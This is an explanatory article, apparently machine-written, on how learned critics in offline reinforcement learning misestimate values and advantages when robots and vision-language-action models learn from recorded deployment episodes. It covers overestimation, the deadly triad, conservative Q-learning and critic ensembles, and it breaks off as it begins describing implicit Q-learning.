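# Value and advantage estimation errors when robots learn offline from deployment data

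## How a learned critic scores recorded robot episodes

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually first train it to imitate the movements of robots that people steer by remote control. Once deployed, the robots record each attempt at a task as an episode (or rollout), which ends in success, failure or a time-out. Some episodes contain corrections, in which a person takes over the robot to fix or avert a mistake. The recorded actions vary widely in quality, and a network that imitated all of them equally would also learn the mistakes.

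Offline reinforcement learning improves a policy using only recorded data, without trying new actions during training. The policy is the rule that chooses the robot's next action, here the VLA. Most methods add a critic, a second learned model that predicts how well an episode will go from a given moment onward. Engineers use these predictions to score each recorded action, then retrain the policy to favour the actions that scored high. The retrained policy therefore depends on how accurate the scores are. In *FluxVLA Engine*, which describes a software platform for training and running VLAs, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) write that the central difficulty of offline reinforcement learning is that value estimates can become unreliable for actions that the recorded data represent poorly.

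### What people still judge

People could in principle grade the steps themselves. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how long this takes, using twelve annotators and 100 recordings of robots handling objects. Scoring progress directly in numbers took an average of 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 76% of the results without revision. Marking only where each subtask ended and which stretches went badly took 1.5 minutes, and reviewers accepted 90%.

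A fleet produces recordings much faster than one person can annotate them. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots for four hours per experiment and collected about 60 robot-hours, or roughly 6.5 million steps at 30 commands a second. One person would need about 90 hours to annotate those four hours of operation at the faster of the two rates, and about 156 hours with direct scoring. These estimates are rough because the two groups used different tasks, but they give the order of magnitude.

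Grading is difficult for reasons besides labour. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) calls it ill-posed to judge an isolated action against the instruction for the whole task, because many different movements can validly advance the same goal. For example, one person folds a shirt sleeves first and another starts from the hem, so a grader who looks at a single movement has no one correct movement to compare it with. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) adds that existing progress labels often rest on subjective judgements at a few key frames, which makes them hard to keep consistent across tasks, especially long ones. *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the burden by asking people only whether a stretch of video shows progress, regress or standstill.

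Many current systems need even less labeling, just one mark per episode. In *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), people label each attempt as a success or a failure, give occasional corrections and reset the scene. The robots receive 50 commands a second and have 200 to 600 seconds per task, so a single mark may have to account for 10,000 to 30,000 steps. *PACE* (2026) describes the same problem in episodes that span hundreds of control steps, with the outcome appearing only at the end. The critic's job is to spread that outcome back over the steps, which researchers call credit assignment.

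A system can also learn without a critic, by imitating what worked in similar situations rather than estimating what each action was worth. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) covers 96 robots whose operators provide only success or failure marks and resets. A failure mark does not show when the failure began, so the training software takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of a failed episode, finds similar stretches in successful episodes, and trains the policy more often on those.

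Step-level scores seem to add information that outcome marks lack. Cao and colleagues collected 12 new episodes for each of two model-assembly tasks. All the episodes succeeded, so outcome marks could not distinguish one action from another. They weighted the actions by a learned estimate of task progress, and the resulting policies succeeded in 75% and 67% of trials, compared with 50% and 42% for policies that imitated all actions equally. Each figure comes from 12 trials, and the gap on each task is three trials, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

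### The quantities

Reinforcement learning divides an episode into steps $t = 0, 1, \dots, T$. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) is the standard long treatment, but robot work needs only the following.

The state, $s_t = (o_t, \ell)$, consists of the camera and joint sensor readings $o_t$ at step $t$ and the instruction $\ell$. Strictly, this is an observation, because a camera does not capture everything that matters, but Amin and colleagues note that treating it as the full state is a common simplification. The action $a_t$ is the movement command at that step. VLAs usually output a short sequence of $H$ commands at once, called an action chunk, $a_{t:t+H} = (a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1})$.

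The reward, $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$, is a number that engineers attach to each step. Wang and colleagues give 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 everywhere else, while Amin and colleagues charge −1 for every step before the end and add a large penalty for failure. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Many systems multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that an early success counts for more than a late one. The formulas here omit this factor.

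A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the recorded actions, and in deployment data it is a mixture:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Each $\pi_i$ is one source, such as a human operator or last month's version of the policy, and $w_i(s)$ is the share of the recordings of state $s$ that came from that source. No single robot or person acted according to $\pi_\beta$.

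A state-value critic estimates the average return from a state when the behaviour policy carries on from there:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

With a reward of −1 per step, and if every attempt succeeds, $V$ is minus the average number of steps still to go. With a reward of 1 for success and no discount, it is the probability of success. An action-value critic also fixes the first action:

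$$Q(s, a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

The advantage is the difference between them:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

The advantage of an action measures how much better it is than the average action of the reference policy, here $\pi_\beta$, in the same state. Since $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the behaviour policy's actions, the advantages in any state average to zero over those actions. A competent action can therefore have a negative advantage if skilled people produced most of the recordings of that state.

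A system that has only $V$ can still estimate advantages, because the recording contains what happened next. Over $N$ steps the estimate is

$$A(s_t, a_t) \approx r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage estimate is the sum of the rewards the robot collected over $N$ steps, plus the predicted value of the state it reached, minus the predicted value of the state it started from. Engineers choose $N$ greater than 1 on real robots because a single command lasts a fraction of a second and hardly changes the scene.

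### A shirt in ten steps

In an invented example, a robot folds a shirt in ten steps and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each step is a whole movement, which keeps the table short and lets $N$ be 1. All recorded attempts eventually succeed, and the critic has learned $V$ from many of them.

| Step | What the robot does | Return | $V$ before the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reaches for the crumpled shirt | −10 | −12 | 0 |
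| 1 | grips the collar | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| 2 | lifts the shirt | −8 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | shakes it out and lays it flat in one movement | −7 | −9 | +3 |
| 4 | folds both sleeves in | −6 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | snags the hem and pulls a sleeve loose | −5 | −4 | −3 |
| 6 | smooths the shirt and tucks the sleeve back | −4 | −6 | +1 |
| 7 | folds the shirt in half | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| 8 | folds it again | −2 | −3 | 0 |
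| 9 | lays it on the stack | −1 | −2 | +1 |

The return rises by one at every step whatever the robot does, so it cannot by itself show which actions were good or bad. The critic adds a comparison with other episodes. At step 3, the robot usually needs four movements to get the shirt flat, but this time it needed one. The action value is $-1 + (-5) = -6$ and the state value is −9, so the advantage is +3. At step 5, the robot uses one movement and leaves the shirt in a condition that takes two more to repair on average, so the advantage is $-1 + (-6) - (-4) = -3$. The ten advantages add up to +2 because the episode took 10 steps, two fewer than the 12 predicted at its start.

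### Two ways to train the critic

The first way, called Monte Carlo training, is to fit the critic to the recorded returns. Each state in the shirt episode gets the number in the return column as its target, so the target is −7 at step 3 and −5 at step 5. Over many episodes, the critic's prediction for a state approaches the behaviour policy's average return from that state. O'Reilly's *Temporal-Difference Learning, Q-Learning, and n-Step Algorithms* gives a common drawback of Monte Carlo methods, which is that they cannot update anything until an episode ends. This hardly matters for recorded data, because every episode has already ended.

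The second way is bootstrapping, or temporal-difference training. The target contains only the next reward from the recording, and the critic's own prediction stands in for the rest:

$$y_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1})$$

For step 5 of the shirt episode, the bootstrapped target is $-1 + (-6) = -7$, while the Monte Carlo target is −5. The difference comes from steps 6 and 9, where the robot needed one movement fewer than average for the repair and one fewer for the stacking. The Monte Carlo targets for all earlier states include that luck, while the bootstrapped target uses an average finish instead. An action-value critic learns the same way, with $Q(s_t, a_t)$ moving towards $y_t$.

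Bootstrapping can also combine parts of different episodes. Suppose the robot flattens a shirt quickly and then tears it in one recording, and flattens it slowly and then folds it well in another. Monte Carlo training gives the quick flattening a low target because that episode failed. A bootstrapped target uses the predicted value of a flat shirt, which is learned from both recordings. Wang and colleagues credit this ability for much of their method's better performance on tasks of three to five minutes.

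If the critic's prediction for the next state is too high, the target for the present state is too high as well, and the error passes to earlier states in the same way. Information about rewards also spreads backward slowly. With a reward only at the end, the first pass of one-step updates teaches an untrained critic only about the last step. Wang and colleagues therefore sum the rewards over ten consecutive action chunks on long tasks before the critic's prediction enters the target. *GR-RL* (2025) reports severe overestimation on a shoe-lacing robot when a bootstrapped critic predicted single numbers instead of distributions. The overestimation was worst in the early parts of episodes, far from the reward.

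Amin and colleagues chose Monte Carlo training because it is simple and highly reliable, though they concede that it is less optimal than a classic action-value critic. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on four long tasks, with human evaluators scoring each sub-step. Their bootstrapped system scored 0.79 after its offline stage, and their own implementation of Amin and colleagues' method scored 0.77. The bootstrapped system reached 0.91 only after further training during deployment. The two methods also turn the critic's scores into a policy differently, so the comparison cannot show which kind of critic is better, but there is no sign that the choice of critic alone makes a large difference.

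### The loop, and where errors get in

Around the critic sits a cycle that engineers can repeat as often as they like:

1. They deploy the current policy on the robots, often with people standing by to take over.
2. The robots record images, joint positions and the actions they executed.
3. A person marks each finished episode as a success or a failure, and a fixed rule turns the mark into rewards.
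4. Engineers train the critic on the episodes collected so far.
5. They run the critic over the recordings and compute an advantage for each action.
6. They retrain the policy to favour the actions with high advantages, and the next round begins.

Amin and colleagues run these steps in batches, for instance with 300 shirt-folding episodes from four robots per round. Wang and colleagues run them concurrently and send a new policy to the fleet after every 50 training steps.

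Deployment determines which situations will be common in the critic's data and which will be rare, though it involves no estimate. Errors can first enter during recording. *RoboFQE* (2026), a method for predicting a policy's performance from recordings, describes how two situations with different futures can look the same to the cameras, so any critic that works from those images must give both the same value. This could happen with a shirt that has a sleeve caught underneath. Li and colleagues point out that the data must also keep the source policy and the interventions, because otherwise nobody can later tell the robot's actions from a person's.

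One wrong mark shifts the return of every step in the episode. Marks can also come late, so the data from the fleet of 96 robots excludes the last third of a second of each failed episode, which may show what happened after the task had already failed.

Training the critic adds errors where examples are few. If only a handful of recordings show the shirt with its sleeve pulled loose, the critic might learn −3 for that state instead of −6. The clumsy movement at step 5 would then have an advantage of $-1 + (-3) - (-4) = 0$ and look average, while the repair at step 6 would have an advantage of $-1 + (-4) - (-3) = -2$ and look like a mistake. The same wrong estimate makes the first score too high and the second too low.

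Scoring magnifies the relative effect of any error left in the critic's values, because an advantage is a small difference between large numbers. In an episode of 10,000 steps, a slip that delays the robot by two seconds changes the value by about 100 steps, or 1% of the range, so a critic that is accurate to within 1% may still miss it.

Whether retraining adds its own errors depends on the method. Amin and colleagues use scores only for recorded actions. Wang and colleagues adjust the policy using the gradient of $Q$ at actions that an imitation-trained copy of the policy generates during training, so the critic must estimate values for actions that no robot has taken.

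## Why critics overrate actions that the data do not contain

An action-value critic can estimate more than the worth of what the robots did. Engineers can train it to predict the return that would follow if the robot took the best available action at every later step. A policy that follows such a critic can outperform the people and older policies that produced the recordings. The standard method is Q-learning, which moves the estimate $Q(s_t, a_t)$ towards the target

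$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

Here $a'$ is any action the robot could take in the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which the earlier formulas omitted but which matters here. The bootstrapped target in the shirt example used $V(s_{t+1})$, an average over recorded actions. The maximum also covers actions that nobody recorded, which pushes the critic's values upward.

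### How one wrong estimate spreads

Suppose a recording shows a robot laying a shirt flat and then folding in the left sleeve. To score the first movement, the training software takes the reward and the next state (the flat shirt) from the recording. But it then takes the critic's maximum value over every movement the robot could make with the flat shirt, including dragging it off the table by the collar. A two-armed robot with 14 joints and ten settings per joint has $10^{14}$ possible commands at each instant, and the recordings contain very few of them for any one state.

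The critic is a neural network, so it outputs a value estimate for any action, recorded or not. For an unrecorded action, the estimate depends on how the network extrapolates from other inputs. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

Some of these estimates are too high and others too low. Taking the maximum selects the highest, which is more likely to be an overestimate, so the target for laying the shirt flat is too high. Training then carries this error into the estimated value of that movement, which is in the data, and bootstrapping passes it back to earlier movements.

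Robot actions are usually continuous, so software cannot compare them all. Many methods instead train a policy network to output actions with a high $Q$ and use those actions in the target. This network also drifts towards overrated actions, because it is trained to maximise the estimate whether or not the estimate is correct.

### The size of the bias

Suppose a state has ten possible actions, each of which leads to success half the time. Success earns 1 and failure 0, so every action has a true value of 0.5. Suppose also that the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, or about 0.65. The highest of 100 estimates would average about 0.75, and the highest of 1,000 about 0.82.

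Bootstrapping turns this small bias into a large one. Let $b$ be the average amount by which the critic overrates an action. The target inherits $b$ from the next state, gains another 0.154 from the maximum and shrinks by the factor $\gamma$. The bias stops growing when

$$b = \gamma\,(0.154 + b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{\gamma \times 0.154}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.98$, the critic's bias approaches about 7.5, although no real return can exceed 1. A critic that starts without bias overrates actions by 0.15 after one round of updates and by 0.59 after four, when its estimate of 1.09 is already above the maximum return. After 50 rounds the bias is 4.8.

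The bias can also grow with distance from the end of the episode. The last step has no next state, so its target is the reward alone and has no bias. A state ten decisions earlier can have a bias of up to about 1.4 in this example. This fits the report in *GR-RL* that a shoe-lacing robot's critic overestimated most in the early parts of episodes.

The calculation assumes that every state adds a new error of the same size. Real errors are smaller near recorded actions, and similar actions tend to have similar errors, so the result of 7.5 illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the error of a particular robot's critic.

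Overestimation also occurs when the errors are not normally distributed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a lower bound for any set of errors that sum to zero across equally good actions. For $m$ actions with a mean squared error of $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. This bound is 0.033 in the example, and an overestimate of that size at every state would grow to a bias of about 1.6.

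"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" also showed that overestimation can occur without noise. One example fitted a curve to the exact values of each of ten actions at sampled states, leaving out different states for each action. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves matched every sampled point but had larger errors between points, which increased the overestimation. Large neural networks are flexible in the same way.

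A uniform bias would do no harm, because adding 7.5 to every value leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. In practice the bias differs between states and actions, so bootstrapping spreads wrong information about which states are better. When van Hasselt and colleagues trained a Q-learning program on Atari video games, its scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double Q-learning, chooses the action with one set of network weights and evaluates it with another, so an error in one set is less likely to inflate the target. Later experiments showed that such safeguards are not enough when the data are fixed.

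### Why practice corrects the error and a fixed dataset does not

A robot that learns while it acts tests its own overestimates. Suppose the critic gives an action a value of 0.75 when its true value is 0.5. The policy favours the action, the robot tries it 20 times, and about ten attempts succeed. Training on these results pulls the estimate down towards 0.5. The policy then favours the next overrated action, and the robot tests it in the same way. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even help here, because it sends the robot to situations where it has little data.

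With a fixed dataset, an action that the data do not contain stays untried during training. The critic's value for that action is never updated toward a target of its own, so no recorded outcome corrects it directly, but the targets for other actions still use it. Further training therefore spreads the error instead of removing it. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) still gives this as the central reason that overestimation is worse offline.

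But live practice can lower performance. *SMAC* (de Lara and Shkurti, 2026) trained policies and critics offline in simulated tasks, then let them continue learning online. With established methods, performance often dropped immediately, before any recovery. The paper repeated the test in two environments with increasingly large datasets from a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when the dataset was large enough to learn an optimal policy, online updates quickly undid what the system had learned offline.

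One explanation for the drop is that the policy moves into poorly covered states and actions, where the critic's errors affect the policy before new data can correct them. De Lara and Shkurti also propose a geometric explanation, in which a region of poorly performing networks separates the offline solution from the better online solution. Their method avoided the drop on all six of their tasks, so the drop is not inevitable. On a physical robot, however, the failed attempts that correct a critic can damage equipment.

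### The experiments that isolated the effect

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the problem on simulated robots such as Hopper, a single leg that earns reward for hopping forward. They used DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a critic together with a policy network that seeks actions with a high $Q$. In each test a DDPG agent learned from a dataset without acting itself. They filled the dataset in four ways:

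| Dataset | Who produced the actions | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | another DDPG agent during its whole training, with strong random noise for variety | 1 million |
| Concurrent | another DDPG agent, while both agents learned from the same growing dataset | 1 million |
| Imitation | a fully trained DDPG agent acting as an expert | 1 million |
| Imperfect demonstrations | an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise | 100,000 |

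On the final-buffer, concurrent and imitation datasets, the agent that learned offline performed much worse than the agent that had produced the data. Its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The imperfect demonstrations were used mainly to compare remedies, and DDPG also did poorly on them.

The concurrent dataset gives the cleanest comparison. Both agents used the same algorithm and data, but only one of them chose the actions in that data. That agent's values stayed stable, while the other agent performed far worse in every trial. Because they shared the data, its amount and quality can't explain the gap.

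An agent trained on expert data failed to learn the task because its critic overrated actions the expert had never taken, and the agent soon switched to them. A dataset of expert actions contains few mistakes, so it gives the critic little evidence that other actions are bad.

A small example by Fujimoto and colleagues shows how this happens, using an older method that estimates values from similar recorded cases. Action B earns a reward of 1 in state 0, and all other choices earn nothing. The best behaviour alternates between B in state 0 and A in state 1, and the dataset contains only those two steps. Because each action was recorded only once, the method applies each action's value to both states. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it gives B a value of about 5.3 and A about 4.7 in both states, so it chooses B in state 1, where B earns nothing, even though both recorded steps were optimal.

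Their remedy was batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). It trains a separate network to imitate the recorded actions, draws ten candidate actions from it, adjusts each slightly and picks the one with the highest $Q$. BCQ matched or beat the policy that had produced the data on all four datasets, and its value estimates stayed stable. The one method that did better was plain imitation, on the imitation dataset, which contains expert data.

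When Fujimoto and colleagues increased the permitted adjustment on the expert data, performance fell and the values became less stable. The data and the rest of the algorithm stayed the same, so this also supports the claim that distance from the recorded actions causes the damage.

They also trained a policy to choose actions to which four or ten separate critics gave similar values. The values stabilised, but the policy still chose different actions from the expert and performed worse than BCQ, so stable values don't guarantee a good policy.

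Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, studied how the error accumulates. They write $\zeta_k(s, a)$ for the critic's total error after round $k$ and $\delta_k(s, a)$ for the new error that round $k$ adds. The two satisfy

$$\zeta_k(s, a) \le \delta_k(s, a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\zeta_{k-1}(s', a')]$$

The critic's total error is at most the new error from the current update plus the discounted largest error over all actions at the next state. Training minimises the new error only on recorded state-action pairs, so it can stay large on the others, and the bound includes these errors because it takes the largest error over all actions. In an experiment in a small grid world, large errors spread from rarely recorded regions into well-recorded ones.

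In one experiment, the SAC algorithm was trained on different amounts of expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Its policies earned negative returns while its critic predicted very large positive ones, and adding data did not close the gap.

The kind of data mattered more. Kumar and colleagues built datasets of one million steps each from a random policy, a half-trained policy and a near-optimal policy, and averaged results over five random seeds. Their unmodified baseline, TD3, often did well on the random data but failed on the near-optimal data, even though it takes the lower of two critics' estimates to limit overestimation. A random policy tries every action with equal probability, so the critic has examples of whatever action it rates highest. Fujimoto and colleagues found the same on two simpler tasks, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, where DDPG learned from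 only 5,000 random steps.

Random data do not solve the problem for real robots, because a robot moving at random will almost never fold a shirt. Data from a deployed fleet are probably closer to the half-trained and near-optimal datasets, since companies deploy policies that already succeed fairly often. Such data include useful states but few different actions in each.

Kumar and colleagues' method, BEAR, allows any action that the behaviour policy takes with reasonable probability, without requiring the new policy to take it equally often. It beat both BCQ and TD3 by large margins on data from a half-trained policy, where BCQ mostly reproduced the recorded behaviour. Staying close to the data, as BCQ does, prevents bad value estimates but can also prevent improvement. BEAR did not remove the problem completely, because its performance still sometimes declined in long training runs.

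Later work repeated the main finding outside simulated robots. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing methods on several Atari games, with data from one behaviour policy per game. It reports that these methods did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and that the strongest methods also had stable value estimates. The best performer was a version of BCQ that the paper introduced, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the failure of the unmodified methods does not depend on it.

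### Bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation

A bootstrapped critic's values can also grow without limit even if its targets take no maximum over actions. This can happen when bootstrapping is combined with function approximation and off-policy learning, a combination Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad". Function approximation means that one network represents the values of all states, so an update for one state also changes the values of others. Off-policy learning means that the data come from a different policy than the one whose values the critic is learning.

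van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the danger with an example that has two states and no rewards, so that both true values are 0. The critic has a single weight $w$ and assigns the value $w$ to state 1 and $2w$ to state 2. State 1 leads to state 2. If training uses only the step from state 1, the target is $\gamma \times 2w$ and the current estimate is $w$, so each update changes $w$ in proportion to

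$$2\gamma w - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

With $\gamma = 0.98$, the TD error is $0.96w$, which is positive whenever $w$ is. Each update raises $w$ and thereby raises the target by even more. With a step size of 0.1, a weight of 1 grows to about 98 after 50 updates. An agent that learned from its own experience would visit state 2 many times for each visit to state 1, and those updates would pull $w$ back to 0. There is no choice of actions in this example, so maximisation bias does not cause the growth.

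To see how often value estimates become unstable in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 variants of a deep Q-learning program on 57 Atari games, three times each. Given the rewards and discount factor, no true value could exceed 100, so they counted every run with a larger estimate as unstable. Plain Q-learning was unstable in 61% of runs. Computing the targets with a separate, slowly updated copy of the network made instability much rarer, as did summing rewards over more steps before bootstrapping. Larger networks and more selective sampling of the data made it more common.

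Estimates often passed a million, but they usually came back below 100, and none grew without bound. This weakens the theoretical concern about divergence, but it is little reassurance for fixed datasets, because these programs kept collecting new data as they played. Even if a critic's values later return to a plausible range, the policy may also have been trained on bad scores in the meantime.

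The triad alone does not predict failure. TD3 often did well when it learned from random data, even though all three ingredients were present. Conversely, the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a case in which training diverged even though the agent learned from its own behaviour. Fixed datasets were so damaging in the experiments of Fujimoto and Kumar because the triad was combined with targets that depended on unrecorded actions.

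### Unseen actions and unfamiliar states

Extrapolation error can come from an unfamiliar action or an unfamiliar state. Action-side error occurs when the state is familiar but the action is not. For example, thousands of recordings may show a flat shirt on the table, but none show the robot dragging it off. State-side error occurs when few or no episodes reached the state, such as a shirt hanging from one gripper by a sleeve. In such states, the critic may misjudge even the recorded actions.

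Methods that never evaluate unrecorded actions avoid overrating those actions, but they can still overrate recorded ones. Suppose one episode reached the hanging shirt, the robot caught the loose end, and the critic learned a value of 0.9 for attempting the catch. If the attempt succeeds 60% of the time, a caught shirt is worth 0.9, and a dropped shirt is worth 0.2, the true value is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. The critic overrates the recorded attempt by 0.28.

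Maximisation bias can also occur among recorded actions. Suppose ten episodes reached the hanging shirt and tried ten different movements, each with a true success rate of 50%. The chance that at least one succeeded is 99.9%. If the critic learns each outcome separately, it will assign the best recorded movement a value near 1 instead of 0.5. In a familiar state, this luck would average out over hundreds of similar attempts.

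Fujimoto and colleagues proved a version of this for small problems in which the critic stores every value separately. A dataset gives a policy's values without error under every possible reward only if its transition probabilities match the real ones wherever the policy goes. If each action always has the same outcome, one recording of it is enough. If outcomes vary, as when a gripper grasps cloth, an exact match may require infinitely many recordings. Their guarantee that the restricted method does at least as well as the behaviour policy therefore assumes that outcomes never vary.

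A robot that takes only common actions can still reach states that the dataset hardly contains. Suppose its policy may take any action that accounts for at least 10% of the recordings in a state. Five consecutive choices at that limit would occur together in only one recorded episode in 100,000.

Kumar and colleagues' error bound for restricted policies has the same weakness. It includes a factor of roughly $1/f$, where $f$ is the share of the data that comes from the rarest state the policy can still reach, so the bound grows as that state gets rarer. Kumar and colleagues leave direct limits on the states a policy visits to future work and consider them especially useful for data from mixtures of policies, which is what a deployed fleet produces.

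Among current robot systems, Wang and colleagues' critic can be affected by both kinds of error. Amin and colleagues' Monte Carlo critic avoids the action-side error, but it still needs accurate values in states that few episodes reached.

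## Pessimism and learning only from recorded actions

Researchers have two main ways to stop a critic from overrating actions. One, called pessimism, lowers the critic's estimates where data are sparse. The other trains the critic without ever estimating the value of an unrecorded action. Most of these methods appeared between 2020 and 2022 and were tested on simulated robots. Teams that train VLAs now reuse parts of them.

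### Conservative Q-learning

The best-known form of pessimism is conservative Q-learning (CQL). Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the usual training on bootstrapped targets $y$ and added a penalty. In each recorded state, training minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

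Here $\mu$ stands for the actions that the new policy would take, which tend to be the ones the critic rates highly. The penalty pushes the values of those actions down and the values of the recorded actions up, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. If the critic stores every value separately, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

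The correction to an action's estimated value depends on how often the new policy chooses the action relative to how often it appears in the recordings. If an action makes up 2% of the recordings but 20% of the new policy's choices, its estimated value falls by $9\alpha$. If it makes up 80% of the recordings and 60% of the choices, its estimated value rises by $0.25\alpha$.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the resulting values are a lower bound when averaged over the policy's actions in each state. Single actions that are common in the data can still have estimates that are too high. A version without the upward push gives a lower bound on the value of every action, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, reports that it tends to underestimate too much.

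The guarantee also requires an $\alpha$ large enough to outweigh the sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a state. The error for a state with one visit is ten times that for a state with 100. Since the same $\alpha$ applies to the whole dataset, an $\alpha$ large enough for the rarest states makes the estimates for common states more pessimistic than necessary.

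Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a public set of simulated tasks with fixed datasets. A random policy scores about 0 on these tasks and an expert about 100. For a two-legged walker, with data from an expert and a half-trained policy, CQL scored 98.7 and the next best method 11.3. CQL's gains were small when one policy had produced all the data. Deployment data are mixed, so the mixed-data result is more relevant. But on recordings of people steering a simulated hand, CQL scored below 10 on three of four tasks, though it usually beat plain imitation.

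On physical robots, Q-Transformer uses a related penalty. Some later variants also calibrate the lowered values, to prepare the critic for further live practice.

### Ensembles of critics

CQL lowers values according to how common an action is in the data, whereas ensemble methods lower them according to how uncertain the critic is. Engineers train several critics that differ only in their random starting weights. Training fits them all to the same targets on recorded actions, so they tend to agree there and differ elsewhere. The software then uses either the lowest estimate or a lower confidence bound, which is the critics' average minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

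These two choices are closely related. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) point out that the lowest of $N$ normally distributed estimates lies a predictable number of standard deviations below the average, about 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for ten and 3.04 for 500. The highest of ten noisy action values was too high by the same 1.54 standard deviations, so taking the minimum uses the effect that causes the bias to correct it. On data from a simulated runner, An and colleagues found that taking the minimum of ten critics lowered the estimated values of random actions much more than those of recorded ones.

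A few critics are sometimes not enough, and a simulated hopping robot needed 500 for stable training. An and colleagues attribute this to the critics' value estimates sloping the same way near a recorded action. If every critic predicts that gripping slightly further left is slightly better, their predictions will also agree for a grip still further left, even if no robot has tried it. Adding a training term that makes the slopes differ cut the number of critics needed to about a tenth.

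Zhang and colleagues compute a lower bound from only two critics by subtracting one standard deviation from the mean of their estimates, which gives the lower of the two. They use this bound to shift the next action in the target towards nearby actions on which the critics agree more. Their tests were also in simulation.

#### Why the critics must be independent

Many ensemble methods compute one pessimistic target from all the critics and train every critic on it. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that sharing a target this way can raise the value estimates. In their analysis of very wide networks, the penalty on an action is a weighted sum of the critics' spread at that action and at others in the data. The weights depend on how the network generalises between actions, and some can be negative, so the penalty can increase an action's estimated value.

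Suppose the spread is 0.1 at the action itself and 0.5 at another action, which has a weight of −0.4. With shared targets, the penalty is $0.1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.1$, so subtracting it raises the value by 0.1.

Independent critics each train on their own predictions, and the software measures their spread only at the end. In the example, if the errors at the two actions are unrelated, the penalty is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + (0.4 \times 0.5)^2} \approx 0.22$. The penalty never becomes a bonus because a standard deviation cannot be negative.

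Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small random problems, and in 221 of them shared targets raised the value of at least one action. They also tested AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot must combine parts of different recordings to cross a maze. Shared targets failed completely there with both four critics and 64. On the two datasets from the largest maze, 64 independent critics scored 73 and 71, while four independent critics scored 47 and 58. The code for shared and independent targets differs by two lines.

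The evidence is mixed on simpler walking and running tasks. With four critics, a shared minimum performed about as well as independent critics, but with 64 it did much worse on seven of 12 datasets. An and colleagues also used a shared minimum on such tasks, and their results improved as they added critics. Independence therefore seems most important when a critic must pass values across many steps, as in long robot tasks.

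Ensembles also take a lot of compute and memory. *DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) trains a VLA with a critic of about 670 million parameters, so 64 copies would hold 43 billion. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried lighter ensembles that share most of their weights, but these failed on the mazes with most settings. Among VLA systems, ALOE does use an ensemble of critics.

When a dataset contains no bad actions, the critics have no examples from which to learn that an unusual action is bad. For such data, Ghasemipour and colleagues had to add a penalty like the one in CQL.

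### Implicit Q-learning

A critic can avoid unrecorded actions altogether if its target uses the next action from the recording, $r_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$. But this gives the value of average behaviour, so one good continuation among many poor ones hardly raises the estimate. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found a way to estimate the value of the best recorded actions instead. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains two networks in alternation:

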